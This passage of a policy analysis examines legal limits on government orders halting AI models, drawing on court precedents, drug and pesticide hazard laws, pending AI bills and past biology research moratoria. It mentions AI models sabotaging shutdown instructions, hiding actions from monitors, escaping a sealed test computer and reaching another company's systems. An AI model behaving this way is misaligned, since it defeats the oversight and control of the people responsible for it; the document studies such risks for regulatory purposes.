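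After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German state of Hesse ordered the utility RWE, without first consulting it, to shut its Biblis reactors for three months. The state's highest administrative court ruled in 2013 that the order was unlawful, partly because RWE had not had a chance to respond. Nothing at Biblis had changed that month, so it was hard to argue that there was no time for a hearing. A government that halts one company's AI models after an accident involving another company's could also struggle to justify acting without a hearing.

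### Whether a halt restrains speech

AI developers, unlike aircraft makers and mine operators, can claim that a halt censors them. US courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before anyone has heard it.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin granted the government's request to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. The judge doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster, and the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed injunctions against disclosing such secrets. Six months after the injunction, a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information from another writer, and the government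 dropped the case before the appeals court ruled.

Officials would like to apply the judge's reasoning to AI, since a model that helps someone make a weapon faster poses much the same problem. The decision is a limited precedent, though, because it came from one trial judge and no higher court reviewed it. The outcome of the case is also discouraging for anyone who hopes to contain a model's weights by court order after copies have spread.

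In the 1990s, US export rules required a licence to publish encryption code. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his own, and a divided appeals court ruled for him in 1999. It found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadline and no review by a judge. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing, which never took place because the government had relaxed the rules. Two other appeals courts then treated code as protected speech but let the government regulate what the code does. One of them upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

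The Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey and its neighbours, took a narrower view in February 2026. Its opinion appears in the appendix to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). Defense Distributed publishes computer files for 3D-printed guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give them to unlicensed residents. The judges held that the First Amendment covers code only when someone uses it to express or communicate ideas. Courts decide this by considering the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the purpose, and what the code conveys, if anything. The company lost because its complaint included too little detail about any of these factors.

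Defense Distributed argues that this puts the questions in the wrong order. It says that code that communicates is speech, and that a judge should consider what the code can do only when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The company has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

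Model weights would probably have a weak claim to protection as speech under the Third Circuit's approach. Nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code, and their main use is to make a machine run. A developer could answer that researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and that the court in the DVD case protected even machine-readable code when programmers used it to inform one another. This argument is most convincing for a laboratory that releases its weights openly and explains how it trained them. A company that keeps its weights as a trade secret would struggle to argue that it communicates through them.

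The argument for protecting a chatbot's answers as speech is that they are text that people read, that developers deliberately choose what a model will and won't say, much as an editor does, and that readers have their own right to receive information. The argument against is that a model has no constitutional rights, and its developer neither wrote the answer nor knew what it would be. Justice Barrett raised this doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where she questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it hands decisions about content to an AI tool. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output.

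Even if model weights and answers count as speech, the government may still win. When a restriction targets what code does, courts have asked whether it serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. An order to withdraw a model until it stops producing working attack code could pass this test. Withdrawing a general-purpose chatbot from everyone over a narrow jailbreak is harder to defend, because almost all of its output is harmless. A halt on training is the least open to a speech challenge, because the model has not yet produced any output for users.

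### Whether the state must pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and a regulation that goes far enough can count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe demanded compensation because two moratoria had stopped them building for 32 months while planners worked out how to protect the lake. The Supreme Court ruled that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking. Judges have to weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. But the Court suggested that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special scepticism.

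The Court reasoned that land regains its value when a moratorium ends. This is much less true of an AI model, because rivals may overtake a frontier model that is withdrawn for six months, whereas a lakeside plot is unchanged after 32. The developer could therefore claim that a short halt had destroyed most of the model's commercial value. That claim would still face a serious obstacle, because the Supreme Court has said that owners of commercial goods, unlike landowners, should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless.

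Germany had to pay for its exit from nuclear power after utilities sued. A 2002 law gave each reactor a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce. In late 2010 parliament extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. The Fukushima accident happened months later, and in the summer of 2011 parliament reversed itself and set a closing date for every reactor, the last at the end of 2022.

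In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld Germany's nuclear exit. It held that the state had not expropriated the utilities, because it had restricted how they used their plants without acquiring anything. But the court required a remedy for two kinds of loss. The new closing dates left RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall unable to use all the electricity allowances they had received in 2002. Some companies had also invested in their plants between October 2010 and March 2011 because parliament had just promised longer operating lives. After years of further dispute, including a Vattenfall claim before an international arbitration tribunal, the government agreed in March 2021 to pay about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE received €880 million, and two other utilities shared the rest.

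The German state compensated the utilities for specific commitments it had broken, but not for the profits they might have made if parliament had kept the 2010 extension. US AI developers have no comparable promise that they may run a model for a given number of years, so the ruling would help them little even if a US court followed it. Their position would improve if a future licensing law approved models for fixed terms, or if officials urged companies to build data centres and then barred the companies from using them.

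A developer that expected the government to cover all its losses from a halt would have little reason to spend money on avoiding one. Compensating only for losses caused by the government's broken promises, as Germany did, protects investors who relied on the law and preserves most of the incentive to avoid a halt.

### What makes an order likely to survive

A halt order is most likely to survive in court if Congress has clearly authorised it and officials explain in writing what they found wrong with the particular model. The order should expire on a fixed date unless officials renew it, and the developer should be able to get before a judge within days. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a similar US law, with a separate body to evaluate models so that the officials who impose a restriction have tested findings to rely on. The proposal also requires restrictions to be proportionate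 and puts the burden of proof on the government throughout. It would also help to state in writing what must happen before the developer can resume, because a judge can more easily accept a halt that the developer can end.

The rulings on presidential power and emergency hearings apply to AI with little adjustment, because their reasoning isn't specific to steel or coal. The rulings on evidence depend on the wording of each statute, and *Hornbeck* was only a preliminary decision by one judge. The compensation cases fit worst, because they involve land and reactors, which keep their value for decades, unlike AI models. No ruling about another technology can settle whether model weights and chatbot answers are speech, so any long halt of a popular model is open to a free-speech challenge whose outcome nobody can confidently predict.

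Very short halts may escape these limits because courts may not rule in time. *Youngstown*, an extraordinarily fast case, took eight weeks to reach a final decision. The drilling companies needed fifteen days to get even a preliminary decision. Commerce began to loosen its order against Anthropic after fourteen days.

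## What must be shown before a halt, in AI rules and older hazard laws

A short halt may end before a court rules on it, so the main limit on officials is often what they must show before ordering one. Two older US laws, one on medicines and one on pesticides, let officials stop a product quickly if it poses an "imminent hazard". Officials have rarely used either power.

### Phenformin and DCPA

Since 1962, US drug law has let the health secretary suspend a medicine's approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The secretary must make the decision personally, and only one has ever done so. In July 1977, Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes pill that could cause a buildup of lactic acid in the blood, which killed about half the patients who developed it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already begun the ordinary process of withdrawing the drug, but a campaign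 group had petitioned Califano to act sooner.

Califano considered how much harm phenformin was likely to do before the ordinary procedure finished, whether that procedure would probably end in withdrawal, what would happen to patients who lost the drug, and whether a milder measure would protect them. He then gave doctors about ninety days to move patients to other treatments, which shows how loosely he read "imminent". Doctors who wanted to keep prescribing phenformin sued, and in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977) a federal judge in Washington let the suspension stand.

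The pesticide law similarly defines a hazard as imminent if continued use would probably cause unreasonable harm during the time it takes to cancel a product's registration. To suspend a pesticide without a prior hearing, EPA must also find an emergency that leaves no time for one. In August 2024 EPA used this emergency power for the first time in almost forty years, against DCPA, a weedkiller that farmers sprayed on broccoli, cabbages and onions. The agency had concluded that DCPA could disrupt thyroid hormones in the unborn children of pregnant farmworkers and cause lasting damage to the children's brains.

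EPA asked the manufacturer, AMVAC, for the key thyroid study in 2013. The study was due in January 2016, but AMVAC did not submit it until August 2022. AMVAC kept selling DCPA in the meantime, and EPA could not easily make the finding required for a halt without data that only AMVAC had been ordered to produce. A law that demands strong evidence before a halt can therefore reward a company for being slow to investigate its own product.

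EPA could also suspend a pesticide because its manufacturer had not supplied required data, without proving that the pesticide was dangerous. In April 2022 it gave notice that it would use this power against DCPA, and AMVAC submitted the thyroid study four months later. AMVAC must have started the study before the notice, so the notice can't fully explain the submission, but it meant that further delay could lead to suspension.

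Secretaries have suspended only one drug in more than sixty years. They seldom need to issue a formal order, because drug companies usually withdraw a dangerous product when the FDA presses them to. The power may influence those negotiations, or companies may give way because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and a count of suspensions can't show which. The count does show that a developer facing a similar trigger should expect very few formal halts, and that the threat will have to work mostly through negotiation if it works at all.

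### The triggers in AI laws and bills

Lawmakers writing AI rules have mostly either required officials to find a danger before a halt, as the drug and pesticide laws do, or allowed a halt when the developer has skipped a required step. One House bill instead requires a particular kind of incident.

That bill is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23. Another House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has the most detailed halting power of the US proposals. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had released a broader discussion draft in June, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes. In the Senate, Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act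 of 2025.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | What officials can stop | Finding required | Duration | Review | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National market surveillance authority | AI systems on the market or in use | The system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and breaches the Act | No fixed end | National courts; other member states and the Commission can object | For most breaches, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
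| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | General-purpose models on the market | Restriction or recall is necessary and appropriate | No fixed end | EU courts | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | Nothing | None | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation of the disclosure duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Nothing | None | None | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
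| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department, which runs the evaluation programme | Release | The developer has not complied with the programme | Until the developer complies | Ordinary courts | At least $1 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Operation of a model and access to it | A "covered incident" has occurred | No fixed end | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order; $2 million a day for other violations |
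| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Development, release and internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Agency hearing; federal court after a final order | Up to $10 million a day per violation; prison for wilful violations |
| Warner's July bill | Attorney General, on referral from a standards agency | Release | The developer did not give the National Security Agency access 21 days before release | Until the developer complies | Ordinary courts | At least $100,000 a day |
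| Senate draft, September 2026 | Not settled | Release | The model is unsafe | No text published | Federal court | No text published |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | A court, at the government's request | A model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Not reported | The court rules first | Not reported |

The European rules and the two state laws have been enacted, although New York's does not take effect until January 2027. The federal rows are all proposals.

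Article 79 of the EU AI Act normally gives a company a chance to correct a fault before an authority pulls its system. If the authority evaluates the system and finds a breach, it gives the company at most fifteen working days to fix or withdraw the system. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict the system. National Law Review reports that the 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so national authorities will have fewer breaches to find until then.

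Article 93 sets a low bar for a measure as strong as restricting or recalling a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks). The Commission can make a provider reduce a model's risks only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but the clause on restricting or recalling the model doesn't repeat that condition. The Commission would probably want such an evaluation anyway, because it would have to defend a recall in court. It can also hold talks with the provider first and accept binding promises.

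The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, banned developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law. In both New York and California, officials can fine a developer for not reporting a serious safety incident, but they can't stop the model.

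China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI let regulators suspend a service if its provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the violation is serious. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt models that a company is only developing.

### Skipped steps and past incidents

Under Warner's July bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, officials could easily make their case by showing that a company never handed over its model. Under Warner's bill, a company that released a frontier model without giving the National Security Agency 21 days' access would have seven days to withdraw it and provide the access. But a company that gave access on time could release the model whatever the agency found, because the agency's security guidance is voluntary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026)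 criticises another proposed framework on similar grounds, because that framework's evaluator could not block a release, and the developer could release the model anyway if the evaluation ran past a deadline.

A developer could therefore avoid either of these halts by cooperating with the tests, without making its model any safer. The tests might still improve safety indirectly by producing evidence that officials could use under some other power, as the data demand did for DCPA. Hawley called his bill "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

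The Kill Switch Act would go further, requiring companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models and letting the Homeland Security Secretary order them to do so after a covered incident. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended, even if no harm results.

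*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the power as covering AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text is narrower. The Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", so a model that merely could cause a catastrophe would not be enough. A past incident is easier to prove than a forecast, but this requirement also gives a company a reason to avoid recognising incidents, because it must report any incident within fifteen days of becoming aware of it. To counter this, the bill requires officials to consider whether the company came forward voluntarily when they set a fine.

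The fine for defying a shutdown order, up to $20 million a day, could reach $7.3 billion over a year. A company whose model earned more than that could in theory afford to pay and keep defying the order, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce it. The Secretary would not have to lift the order by any date or say what would end it. A company could petition for reconsideration, but the petition would automatically fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days.

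### Imminent catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act is the closest of these proposals to the old hazard laws. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable, material risk that the model will contribute to at least fifty deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

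The sponsors define an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". That wording lowers the bar considerably, because a risk can be present today even if the disaster it might lead to is years away. A court could read it more narrowly, since Congress would presumably have had a reason for including the word "imminent". Califano and EPA could measure imminence against the months or years that the ordinary procedure would take. The FRONTIER Act has no slower procedure for stopping a dangerous model, so a judge would have no such period to use for comparison.

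The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within thirty days of that request. The Secretary would also have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding with reasons and would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

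Every order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and, if the developer could remove the danger, how to do so. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those criteria, and would have fourteen days to answer a request to lift it. An order could also allow work on a model only under certain conditions, such as specified security measures. A developer under such an order would know which safety work to pay for, unlike Anthropic in June 2026.

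Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, unless the developer claimed the law itself was unconstitutional. Commerce's restrictions on Fable 5 lasted nineteen days, and a halt that short could begin and end under a provisional order without a judge examining the evidence for it. The sponsors' plan would let developers have a fairly quick hearing, but the department that issued the order would hold it.

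The FRONTIER Act would also become the only authority federal officials could use to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so they could no longer use export controls for that purpose. An administration might avoid this limit by giving a different reason, as Commerce did in June when it cited the danger of foreign military-intelligence users. The bill covers restrictions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a court would have to decide how closely to examine whether the stated reason was the real one.

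### A model that fails a containment test

Suppose a company tests whether an unfinished model can break out of a sealed computer. The model succeeds and reaches the company's internal network, where staff stop it. It has harmed no one, and the company hasn't released it. Officials learn of the result and want the company to stop working on the model until it has better isolation.

The government probably couldn't issue an order under the Kill Switch Act. The bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing, which is a sensible way to encourage companies to run hard tests. The measures it lists also concern running a model and giving people access to it, and do not mention training. The answer would be less clear if the model had reached another company's computers, as OpenAI's models did in July. That incident began in a test, but the break-in took place on systems that nobody had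 agreed to include, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether it happened "outside" structured testing.

Article 93 would not help the European Commission either, because the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Under Warner's bill, the company would have no obligations to the National Security Agency until 21 days before release.

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the four that would let officials halt this model, because it covers development and internal use. The failed test shows that the model can evade control by escaping a sealed computer, but officials would also have to connect that failure to a foreseeable, material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Secretary could make a reasonable case if the model were also highly skilled at hacking, but if it were mediocre at everything else, a court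 applying the test from *Hornbeck* might find that the facts did not support the order.

An auditor might bring the failure to the Secretary's attention. The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending, would have to hire an independent auditor with access to their records. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter. The bill would also require developers to report critical safety incidents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, three of the bill's four definitions of such an incident require no harm, but the government could still act only on large events.

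Representative Suhas Subramanyam hopes to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, and began pushing for them after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A specific containment standard would make the hypothetical case much simpler, because officials could cite the failed test as a breach without having to predict a disaster.

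### How strong the power should be

Anthropic supported a statutory halting power in its June 2026 statement, even while Commerce was halting its models. This position makes some sense for a company that expects regulation anyway, since a statute would make its obligations clear and bind its rivals too.

The bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress would create a weaker power than the company's June statement might suggest. Politico published the draft on October 16. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

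Making officials go to court first would protect a developer from an order like the June letter. Judges can issue temporary restraining orders within days, so the delay might be tolerable for a model already on sale with a moderate fault, but it would be much more serious for a model that was copying itself to other computers. The Supreme Court accepted in *Hodel* that inspectors could close a dangerous mine before any hearing, so the Constitution doesn't seem to require Anthropic's approach.

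Safety groups want the government to set rules before an emergency. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on September 16, asking for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards and compulsory independent audits. They also asked Congress to let states go further. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, signed as an individual.

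The groups' letter did not spell out a power to halt development, but binding standards would change how such a power worked. An official could compare a model with a written requirement, much as a mine inspector does, and a developer could make the same check before the official arrived. The threat of a halt would then fall more heavily on careless companies. However, standards are hard to write for a technology that changes every few months, and a company that meets an outdated standard may still be unsafe.

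Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the FRONTIER Act for letting a dangerous model's developer make the first decision to release it, though the group praised the bill for letting the government halt deployment afterwards. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that stands to earn billions from a release is poorly placed to make that judgement. The group argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government should provide independent assurance at first, because a private market for it doesn't yet exist.

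Critics of the June order worry more about how officials would use a strong power. The Cato Institute applies traditional tests of the rule of law, under which people should be able to find out what the rules are and adjust their behaviour before anyone enforces them. Anthropic could do neither. The public learned about the order from Anthropic, and few people had expected the government to use export law in this way. Cato warns that AI companies will now watch constantly for the next creative use of an old statute. That might make them more cautious in general, but they would still not know which precautions to take.

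The Atlantic Council proposes that the Commerce Department publish which capabilities would lead to a review, how severe a problem must be to count as an emergency rather than a fixable bug, how much notice a company would get, and how it could appeal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing models, would do the safety assessment, and the export-control bureau could restrict a model only on the basis of the center's written finding. Emergency orders would expire after thirty days unless officials produced new evidence, and congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours.

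The FRONTIER Act would adopt much of this. It would require written findings and expiry dates, and Congress would get a copy of each order within three days. But the Commerce Secretary would only have to consult the department's new AI security chief, and could issue an order over that official's objection. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment only if the department had published relevant testing methods, so a Secretary who wanted to avoid the assessment would have a reason not to publish any. The department also would not have to make provisional orders public.

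One of the Atlantic Council's remedies would require the executive branch to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access to a model, which is a stricter trigger than in any of the current bills. Officials could have made that finding about phenformin, which was killing patients, but not about a newly released model just found to be able to help design a virus, because nobody would have been harmed yet. The requirement makes sense for a jailbreak that reveals modest hacking advice, the sort of fault Anthropic said Fable 5 had, but it would prevent officials from acting in the cases that most worry supporters of the power to halt models.

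### Where the bills stand

The Senate's main effort had stalled by the end of September. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the draft on blocking unsafe models, which would let a company challenge a decision in federal court. Stan reports that aides and others involved in the talks also described a duty of care requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports Cruz as saying that a committee could not take up the bill until after the November elections at the earliest.

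Warner's July bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. In late September Warner asked the full Senate to pass a different measure, the AI Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, but Cruz blocked it by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). In the House, Kelley reported in August that Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September. As written, that bill would override the transparency, audit and incident-reporting parts of the California and New York laws, a trade that the safety groups oppose.

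Meanwhile, the executive branch has been reviewing models under a voluntary system that an executive order set up in June. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the system's standards were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The Atlantic Council had hoped that Commerce would use the system's framework, due on August 1, to publish its criteria for restricting a model. By mid-October, the administration had still not released the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

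## Case histories of halted biological research

Biologists stopped some of their own gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and could resume them by working out how to contain altered organisms. Since 2014, the US government has twice cut off funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Those researchers had to wait for officials to write a policy, and better containment did not shorten the wait.

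### The recombinant DNA moratorium

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy the combination, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) warned in an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that altered *E. coli* might pass new genes to disease-causing bacteria and spread them widely among people and animals. They conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated".

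The eleven signers asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already carry. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Researchers could continue other gene splicing, although the signers urged caution with animal DNA.

The signers sat on a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which had no power to stop anyone, so no government order backed the moratorium. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The signers had also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, to draw up guidelines, so researchers had reason to expect official rules.

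The moratorium was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Researchers could work towards the second condition by developing containment. In February 1975 about 150 scientists (134 according to Time's *Doomsday*) met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the postponed work could restart under containment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed matching the containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. It called for physical barriers and for biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

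The moratorium lasted seven months, and most of the safety work came after it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, developed a weakened strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients missing from the human gut and died on contact with bile salts. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks. A P3 laboratory had restricted access and ventilation that drew air inwards. NIH also required weakened bacteria for the riskier experiments and prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

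Scientists probably did much of this work because they wanted to resume their research. Curtiss's strain grew poorly and was awkward to use, so few laboratories would have chosen it unless they had to. But scientists might have done the work without a moratorium because they were already worried about the risks. Berg had already put off an experiment with DNA from a monkey tumour virus after a colleague objected in 1971. NIH could also have made containment a condition of its grants without a halt first.

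### The Cambridge moratorium

NIH could enforce its guidelines only on institutions it funded, but a city can regulate anyone within its limits. Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried this in the summer of 1976, after Harvard announced plans for a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work. Residents feared that dangerous organisms would escape into a crowded city. The city council held hearings on June 23, the day NIH released its guidelines, and on July 7. At the second hearing it voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, so lower-risk work continued.

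The council also appointed a board of residents to recommend whether the work should resume. The members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a physician and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, and none had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. In December they recommended letting the research proceed under NIH's guidelines with extra conditions. These included using weakened bacteria in P3 experiments and having the universities check whether any of those bacteria were surviving in laboratory workers' intestines.

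In February 1977 the Cambridge City Council made NIH's guidelines for DNA research binding throughout the city and required each institution to write a manual of its procedures. Mayor Alfred Vellucci proposed an amendment to ban the research, but it failed (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). Vellucci then voted for the ordinance, making the vote unanimous (The Harvard Crimson, *DNA Is Here to Stay*).

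Harvard had planned its containment laboratory before the council acted, so the moratorium can't have caused that investment and may have delayed it. The council did require safety work that NIH had not, and it could enforce the rules against companies as well as universities. In 1980 the biotechnology firm Biogen announced plans for a research and manufacturing plant in East Cambridge, and the council revived its review board to consider rules for commercial production (The Harvard Crimson, 1980). Local regulation had evidently not deterred every company, though it is unclear from this one case how many others went elsewhere.

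### The pathogen funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Some virologists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them spread faster or cause worse disease. This is usually called gain-of-function research, though *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that the term also covers harmless work, such as making bacteria produce insulin. The controversy began when two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The natural virus had killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In early 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary pause, which was planned to last 60 days but lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

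In 2014 staff at federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, which made officials doubt the safety of even high-security laboratories (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*). On October 17, the US government (2014) announced a pause in funding for gain-of-function experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause applied to every federal agency, so a researcher turned down by one agency could not go to another. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the only waiver was for research "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

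The pause had many other gaps. Researchers could still test naturally occurring viruses, track seasonal flu, study isolated genes and run computer models. Officials stopped existing work under federal contracts, but they only asked scientists with existing grants and privately funded laboratories to pause. NIH wrote to the leaders of 18 projects that might be affected, according to the US government's (2014) answers to researchers' questions. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose Wisconsin laboratory had run some of the flu studies, told Greenfieldboyce (2014) that he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about those under way.

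Officials planned to finish within a year, but the pause lasted more than three years, until December 19, 2017. It could end only when the government adopted a new policy, so a laboratory could not shorten its wait by spending more on containment. A safer building did not help a laboratory get a waiver either, because waivers depended on how urgently the country needed the research.

The funding pause therefore gave laboratories little direct reason to spend more on containment, but the accidents that led to it gave them a better one. Some of those accidents had happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which that July had stopped its own high-containment laboratories from shipping biological materials. It reopened them one by one as each passed a safety review, so a laboratory could get back to work sooner by fixing its procedures.

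The policy that ended the funding pause rewarded containment to some extent. The health department began sending proposals to create especially dangerous pathogens to a panel of experts, who weighed safety, benefits and ethics before the department decided on funding (BioCentury, *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research*, 2017). One criterion was whether the institution had shown that it could do the work safely. But the review covered only pathogens likely to be both highly virulent and capable of uncontrolled spread. NIH's director, Francis Collins, said the policy was not a significant shift, because NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the pause (Scientific American, *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*).

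### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

The Covid-19 pandemic revived fears of a laboratory leak, and in 2024 the Biden administration wrote a stricter oversight policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. Institutions had already prepared for it when President Trump ordered its replacement on May 5, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

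Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), relied on the government's control over federal funding. It directed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with weak oversight, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The order applied to any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 pause had named only three kinds of virus. Research was covered if it could have serious consequences for society and sought or achieved one of seven results, such as making an agent more harmful or helping it resist treatment.

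NIH gave its grant holders twelve days to search their projects for such work and said it would accept no requests for exceptions (NIH's *Implementation Update*, 2025). In July 2025 it suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 awards on the disease among them. An NIH official's letter to the White House listed another 172 awards that might also be suspended.

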